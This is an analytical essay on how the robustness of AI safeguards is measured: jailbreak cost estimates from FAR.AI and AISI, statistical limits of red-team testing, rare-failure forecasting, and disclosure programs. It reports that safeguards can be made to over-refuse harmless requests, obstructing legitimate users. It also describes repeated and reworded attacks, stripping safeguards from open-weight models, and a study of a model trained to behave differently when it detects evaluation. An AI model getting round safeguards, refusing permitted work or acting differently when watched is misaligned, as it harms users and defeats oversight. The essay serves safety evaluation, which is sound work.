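Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, one combination in 10 passes the screening, and one in 20 is universal. The attacker then has to try about 20 combinations on average to find a universal one. With screening, each combination takes an average of 17.5 attempts, for a total of $35. Without screening, each takes 103 attempts, for a total of $206. The researchers raise the estimate if the successful combinations are near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different ideas.

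| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | $102 | $307 |
| Biological weapons | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |

The two methods can produce very different prices. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5 and calls this the model's weakest subject. In the table, the price is $206, the highest of the model's four prices. The $24 is apparently a simple average, with no adjustment for near-duplicates. Gemini is more expensive to break than Grok in all four subjects where the search found jailbreaks, so the comparison between the models looks more reliable than any single price.

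For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers found no universal jailbreaks, so they could only estimate a minimum cost of finding one. After 1,000 such combinations fail, a tester can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 work. At that rate, an attacker would have to try over 300 on average, which Timm and colleagues estimate would cost more than $14,200. They give the same minimum for Grok and Gemini on biological weapons. This minimum evidently depends on how many combinations were tried, so it doesn't show that Claude and GPT are equally resistant to attack.

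The minimum also looks too high. Timm and colleagues give $14,200 both for attackers who screen combinations and for those who don't. But if nearly every combination fails the screening, an attacker who screens needs only about 8 attempts per combination instead of 103. By their formula, that would lower the minimum to roughly $1,100. This is still above every price in the table, so the ranking would not change. But the test could show a gap of around tenfold at most, not the "over a hundredfold" in FAR.AI's announcement.

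FAR.AI turned these tests into a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found combination of the techniques should reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says a model can pass and still be insecure, but one that fails lacks defenses other developers already use. It recommends several independent layers of defense, including input and output filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning or activations. Governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

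This seems a sensible use of the results, because whether a model passes or fails against known attacks doesn't depend on the exact dollar figures. But the July results are somewhat dated, since OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models.

### Whose cost?

The price of a random search is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would pay. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29, 2026, and found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 combinations. AISI's experts had earlier developed one in six hours, though OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. Even at $500 an hour, AISI's six hours would cost $3,000, well below $14,200.

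The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned in August raises the same problem. They don't say who found it, but it most likely came from AISI's testing, which OpenAI described in its July 9 system card. FAR.AI tested the model the following week, after OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported. If this was one of them, it may no longer have worked by then. But AISI had warned a few days earlier that similar jailbreaks were still to come, so a method that then found nothing can't establish that the model is secure.

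Measuring the cost of an attack is much better at exposing weak safeguards than at proving strong ones. If an attacker breaks a model for $58, anyone with the same tools can break it for at most $58, and a better attacker may pay less. If a search costing thousands of dollars finds no attack, it sets a minimum cost only for that way of searching. Nasr and colleagues accept the same limit for adaptive attacks, since surviving them does not prove a defense secure.

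An attack also takes less effort once somebody has published a jailbreak, because other attackers only have to find and copy it. AISI's 10-minute break, for example, relied on a weakness that was already public. Testers who measure the effort of a successful attack are therefore measuring the effort of discovering the jailbreak, and their figure stops applying once the jailbreak becomes public or the developer blocks it. Developers can't patch public weights, so for those models the figure may be a poor guide to the risk a year later.

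Developers can also raise the cost of an attack by making their models refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and the company admits they can get in the way of legitimate users. The cost of an attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

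A cheap jailbreak also does not always make a weapon cheap to produce. FAR.AI checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. AISI warns that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use. Attack costs should therefore be used carefully when estimating harm, though these problems matter less when the aim is to test safeguards.

### Why the comparison is still useful

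Supporters can answer many of these objections without claiming the prices are exact. Timm and colleagues say their figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and that for anyone else they show only how models compare. The four models faced the same combinations, requests and judges, so a large difference between them is hard to attribute to the testers' skill.

The researchers also varied the assumptions behind their estimates. Depending on how strictly an attacker screens combinations, the median price of a successful attack ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in the strongest group. This consistency is good evidence for how the models rank against these techniques.

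The same tests can show a developer where a new version has improved. Using expert combinations, FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A single average across all five subjects could have hidden both the improvement on biological weapons and the remaining weaknesses in the other subjects.

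But the ranking might change with a different kind of attack. A model could resist all 67 techniques yet fall quickly to an adaptive attacker, while a model lower on the leaderboard held out longer. For Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the red-teamer's combinations and the random ones rose and fell together across the five subjects, which suggests that both exposed the same weak points. Both sets used the same 67 techniques, though, so this doesn't show how the models would rank against other attacks.

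Like a fixed list of prompts, the standard could become less useful as developers train against it. FAR.AI responsibly gave the companies an unredacted version of its results so that they could improve their safeguards, but they can now also train against the techniques. This is harder than memorizing a list of prompts because the techniques can be combined in millions of ways, and FAR.AI plans to update the set. If it stops doing so, a rise in the price of a successful attack may only mean that developers have trained against the techniques in the test.

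AISI's measurements avoid this problem because its experts can invent new attacks. But experts differ, improve with practice and may get lucky. It would be fairer to have several experts of similar skill attack each model independently, with the same access and time limit, and to publish every result, including the failures. These tests would cost more than an automated search, but the time one person takes to break a model is a weak basis for ranking models with similar results.

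### What the attackers did not try

An attack's cost is easier to interpret if testers also record what they tried, because a long search through variations of one idea is weak evidence that a model is robust. Coverage could help with this record, even if it can't detect attacks.

The record could start with a count of the pairs of attack techniques that were tested together. FAR.AI's 67 techniques form at most about 1,800 pairs that its rules allow, and each combination of techniques can contain many pairs. The 1,500 combinations it tried may therefore include most of these pairs, even though they make up less than 0.002 percent of all possible combinations. Readers could use the count to judge how thorough the search was, and the testers could publish it without revealing how any technique works.

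Such a record could also show which subjects the attackers neglected, which languages they used, and whether they tried long conversations or only single prompts. Testers could then spend their remaining budget on the gaps. Full coverage would be a poor goal for skilled attackers, because they save time by skipping approaches they expect to fail. FAR.AI's red-teamer left out techniques for this reason and found far more jailbreaks than the random search did.

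FAR.AI judges whether two combinations of techniques are near-duplicates by counting the techniques they share. This could miss techniques that have different names but affect the model in almost the same way. Measuring the model's activations might reveal this similarity, but as with neuron coverage, nobody has yet shown that it works better than comparing the prompts.

Such a record can list only the approaches somebody has thought of. The jailbreak that took AISI's expert over 7 hours was new, so a list written beforehand would not have shown it as a gap.

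## The case that no test before release can be enough

Testers can try only a limited number of inputs before a release, but a popular chatbot receives billions afterward. Some researchers therefore argue that better tests lower the risk of attack but can never guarantee that a model is safe, so testing has to continue for as long as people use the model.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share *p* of inputs, and a tester tries *n* inputs picked independently and at random. Each input passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If none fails, the tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely. The highest *p* that remains satisfies:

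(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.03 percent, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. That rate would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

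Public benchmarks are usually much smaller than 10,000 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT have a 73.1 percent chance of producing none. Lowering that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts, and none of the eight suites has that many. For more common failures, at a rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the suites have at least that many.

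Testing a model enough to show that its failure rate is very low is impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes prove that most inputs never cause a failure and test only the rest. Such a proof needs an exact definition of failure, and nobody has one for a harmful answer.

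### Attackers choose their inputs

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's refusals. A random test of 10,000 prompts will almost certainly contain no such prompt, and the bound of 0.03 percent will be correct for ordinary users. But an attacker who finds one can send it every time, and the failure rate for that attacker may be 100 percent.

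The bound can also fail for the public as a whole. If the attacker publishes the prompt, others will copy it, and it will make up a larger share of real use than it did of the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks can make rare failures much more common after release.

### Asking again

A weak prompt may work if an attacker repeats it often enough. A prompt that works once in 1,000 tries on average has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of working at least once in 1,000 independent tries, and a 95 percent chance in 3,000. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 tries without a success to rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000, which is about as many as an attacker needs to be fairly sure of succeeding at that rate.

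In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on five small models with public weights, using the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT without any jailbreak. Each model first wrote one answer per request, always choosing the most probable token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request in the usual random way and used a judge model to identify harmful ones.

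| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from mistakes by the judge. Wrongly flagging one answer in 10,000 would be enough to make 63 percent of the requests look unsafe. But mistakes that affected all five models equally could explain at most the 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B, so most of the increase in the weaker models is probably real.

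A company that runs a closed model can also block a user who sends the same forbidden request thousands of times, but nobody can do that when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

Rewording a request can matter as much as repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. A tester using coverage criteria that treat paraphrases as redundant might drop the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer.

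### Estimating failures too rare to see

Measuring a chance of one in a million by plain repetition would take millions of answers. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled *k* answers from the copy, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated chance = (1/*k*) × sum over the harmful answers of (probability in the original model / probability in the altered copy)

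Suppose only one harmful answer is possible. The copy writes it 20 percent of the time, and the original writes it once in 10,000 times. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 100 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, which equals the original's true rate of 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original, the answer would probably not appear.

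These estimates matched those from plain repetition but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the weights, so outside testers of closed models can't use it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, with no need to build an unsafe copy. It regularly shifts effort to half-written answers that seem likely to end in a failure, judging by the model's internal values.

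A tester may also want to know how many requests will eventually succeed if an attacker keeps trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If *A*(*n*) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in *n* tries, their forecast for a larger number of tries *N* is:

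*A*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *A*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

The tester estimates α from the first *n* tries. A low α means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding, so further tries add little. If 40 percent of requests succeed within 100 tries, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 76 percent with an α of 0.4 and 52 percent with an α of 0.1.

Feng and colleagues used the results of 100 tries to forecast how often attacks would succeed within 1,000. Their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average (the paper's introduction says 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that a test with one try per request can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

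The formula always forecasts a rate that approaches 100 percent as the number of tries grows, so it can't represent requests that the model will never answer. It also applies only to the attack and the requests that the tester used.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how effective the worst prompt will be after release, using a test in which every prompt may have failed to produce the unwanted behavior. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows that behavior. A prompt that has failed 100 times may still have a small elicitation probability, and a larger set of prompts is more likely to include one with a high probability.

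The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

By definition, a share of 1/*n* lies above the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Putting 1/*n* into the equation gives:

score that one prompt in *n* exceeds = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

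(The paper prints the last step with −*b* instead of +*b*.) The tester finds *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test, sets *n* to the number of prompts expected after release, and converts the resulting score back into a probability.

For example, suppose the strongest prompt in 100 works once in 10⁸ tries, and the strongest in 1,000 works once in 10⁴. If the line stays straight, the exponent halves like this each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the strongest prompt in 10,000 should work once in 10² tries, and the strongest in 100,000 once in 10. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

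Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models, with automatically written prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

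The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. If most were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by a factor of thousands. The method is therefore useful as a warning, but a developer shouldn't rely on a single forecast.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling answers. A real attacker would accept any of many different answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75 percent of cases, the forecast was right about whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

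### Where the forecasts stop working

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for sets of prompts at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also assumed that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears after release. The line then describes only the common kinds, so the forecast can be much too low. Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors on real user prompts from the WildChat collection. For prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between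 270 million and 32 billion weights.

One proposal is to train the model itself so that its failures are easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up only 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. On toxic prompts from WildChat, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of about 3.

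This approach is promising, but it needs examples of the rare attacks during training, so it can't prepare a model for an attack that nobody has invented yet. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to score better without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

Angell and colleagues made accurate forecasts for "unseen" requests, but nearly all of these were rewordings of requests in the test set, which made them easier to predict. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and put a random 30 percent of the rewordings in the test set.

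Forecasting weakens the claim that testers can learn nothing about failures they haven't seen. It works best when prompts come from large numbers of ordinary users, or from attackers who keep using the same kinds of prompt. It is much less useful against an attacker looking for a new kind.

### Why behavior in tests doesn't settle behavior elsewhere

The statistical argument leaves open whether a much better test could certify a model. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no test based only on a model's behavior can do so under three assumptions:

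1. The tester observes only a finite set of conversations.
2. Models are able to change their behavior in response to signs of a test.
3. Two possible models behave identically in all the tested conversations but differently in others.

The proof compares these two models. The probability of any conversation is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies:

P(conversation) = P(message 1) × P(reply 1) × P(message 2) × P(reply 2) × …

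Suppose two models give each reply with the same probability in every tested conversation, but one is safe everywhere and the other is dangerous outside the test. If the tester uses the same procedure for both, any given set of results is as likely from one model as from the other, so no rule for interpreting the results can distinguish the models.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such models exist. Engineers reasonably trust load tests, even though one can imagine a bridge that holds every truck except the next one, because they know how bridges behave between the tested loads. So the theorem shows that testing can't provide certainty, but not how likely a well-tested model is to fail. Santos-Grueiro accepts this and calls testing indispensable.

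To show that such models can exist, he trained a small Llama model to output a "refuse" label when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and a "comply" label when they mentioned deployment. On new prompts, it gave the intended label every time. When he reworded the instructions, it did so only 15.9 percent of the time and often produced no valid label. The experiment shows that a model can learn to behave differently in a test, but this one learned to react to particular wording, and he never gave it a real harmful request.

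The assumption that a model can recognize tests hardly matters for attacks by outsiders. Testers can try only a finite number of prompts, and the model may behave differently on others. An attacker can send a prompt that no tester tried, and the model can fail on it even if it can't tell tests from real use. Every jailbreak that testers looked for and missed is an example, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on speculation about deceptive models.

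Santos-Grueiro also proves that the difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use is limited by how much its inputs reveal about whether it is being tested. Making tests look like ordinary use therefore helps against a model that behaves well only when tested, but it does little against an attacker, whose prompts are unlike ordinary use.

Santos-Grueiro recommends examining the values a model computes internally as well as its answers, since two models may reach the same answers through different calculations. This could expose some hidden differences, but testers could still measure those calculations on only a finite set of prompts.

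### Testing after release

People who accept these limits want developers to say what their tests leave uncertain and to keep looking for weaknesses. The easiest step is to publish the remaining risk. A laboratory that finds no harmful answers to 2,100 prompts can report that the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that laboratories already have the numbers to do this. For attacks, they would also have to report who attacked the model, for how long and with how many tries per request, because the 1 in 700 figure doesn't cover attackers who choose their inputs.

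Monitoring after release can catch attacks that the tests missed, for example with detectors that read the model's activations. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real prompts, meaning the highest chance that any one of them produces the harmful behavior, as a sign of how close the model is to failing. The developer could then update its forecast of failures as people start using the model in new ways.

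Products built on language models also need retesting, because they can become less safe even when their own code stays the same. The provider may update the model, someone may edit the standing instructions, or the documents the product draws on may change. Zhou, whose test framework covers language models in regulated software such as clinical research platforms, lists instability under change as one of six categories of risk. Zhou therefore recommends repeating a fixed set of tests over time, along with separate tests using adversarial prompts.

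A fixed set of tests can catch old jailbreaks, such as the one that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but red teams have to search for new ones after each major change.

### Rewarding and reporting jailbreaks

Outsiders will find some of the weaknesses that developers miss, but they often have nowhere to report them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a formal process for reporting jailbreaks. Both run reward programs for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The agreements also don't make clear whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

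Secrecy is useful because a published jailbreak can help attackers before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current confidentiality agreements restrict researchers more than this purpose requires, and mainly protect the companies' reputations. They prefer the program for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic set up after the suspension of Fable 5. It requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, but it doesn't pay them.

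They ask developers for four changes now:

- Confidentiality agreements should protect harmful prompts and answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected companies.
- Developers should publish how they grade severity and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.
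- Reporting programs should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share data on jailbreaks and ways to block them.

Later, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Researchers would keep their findings private for a limited period while the developers fixed the flaws, then receive public credit and a reward paid by the companies. Cybersecurity has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

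The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the repairs took. Outsiders could then tell more easily whether a developer knows about a weakness. The main danger is theft. Working jailbreaks for every leading model would be very valuable to thieves, so the proposal depends on keeping them secure.

### When repair comes too late

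Finding a weakness after release helps only if someone can still fix it. That is often impossible for models with public weights, because people can keep using old copies and can alter them so they no longer refuse harmful requests. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports on a study the university led with FAR.AI. The researchers tested 21 of the most popular models with public weights and found that people could modify all of them to get past their safeguards.

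Monitoring fails for the same reason. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the companies behind such models don't know how people are using them. Removing the safeguards once took time and expertise, but it has become much easier in recent months.

Some people conclude that safety reviews of open-weight models are pointless because criminals will not use the version that a government tests. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes this argument but favors reviewing the models anyway. The argument is a good reason to change the test. If anyone can remove a model's refusals, removing them first and measuring what the model can do is more informative than testing how well they hold. The developer can then decide whether to publish the weights, which is the last decision it fully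 controls.

Repair can also come too late for a closed model if a single successful attack could cause a disaster. Suppose a model will receive a million requests for help with a weapon, and the developer wants less than a 1 percent chance that any of them succeeds. The success rate would have to be below 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 million tests with no successful attack, and even those would not cover an attacker with a new method. A reward program might eventually find the method, but possibly only after someone had used it.

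One harmful answer rarely causes a disaster by itself, since the attacker still needs materials, skill and time, so monitoring may still help after a jailbreak has worked. But where the remaining obstacles are weak, a promise to repair the model later offers little protection. The developer would do better to restrict access from the start, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, although this also keeps the model from people who would use it for defense.
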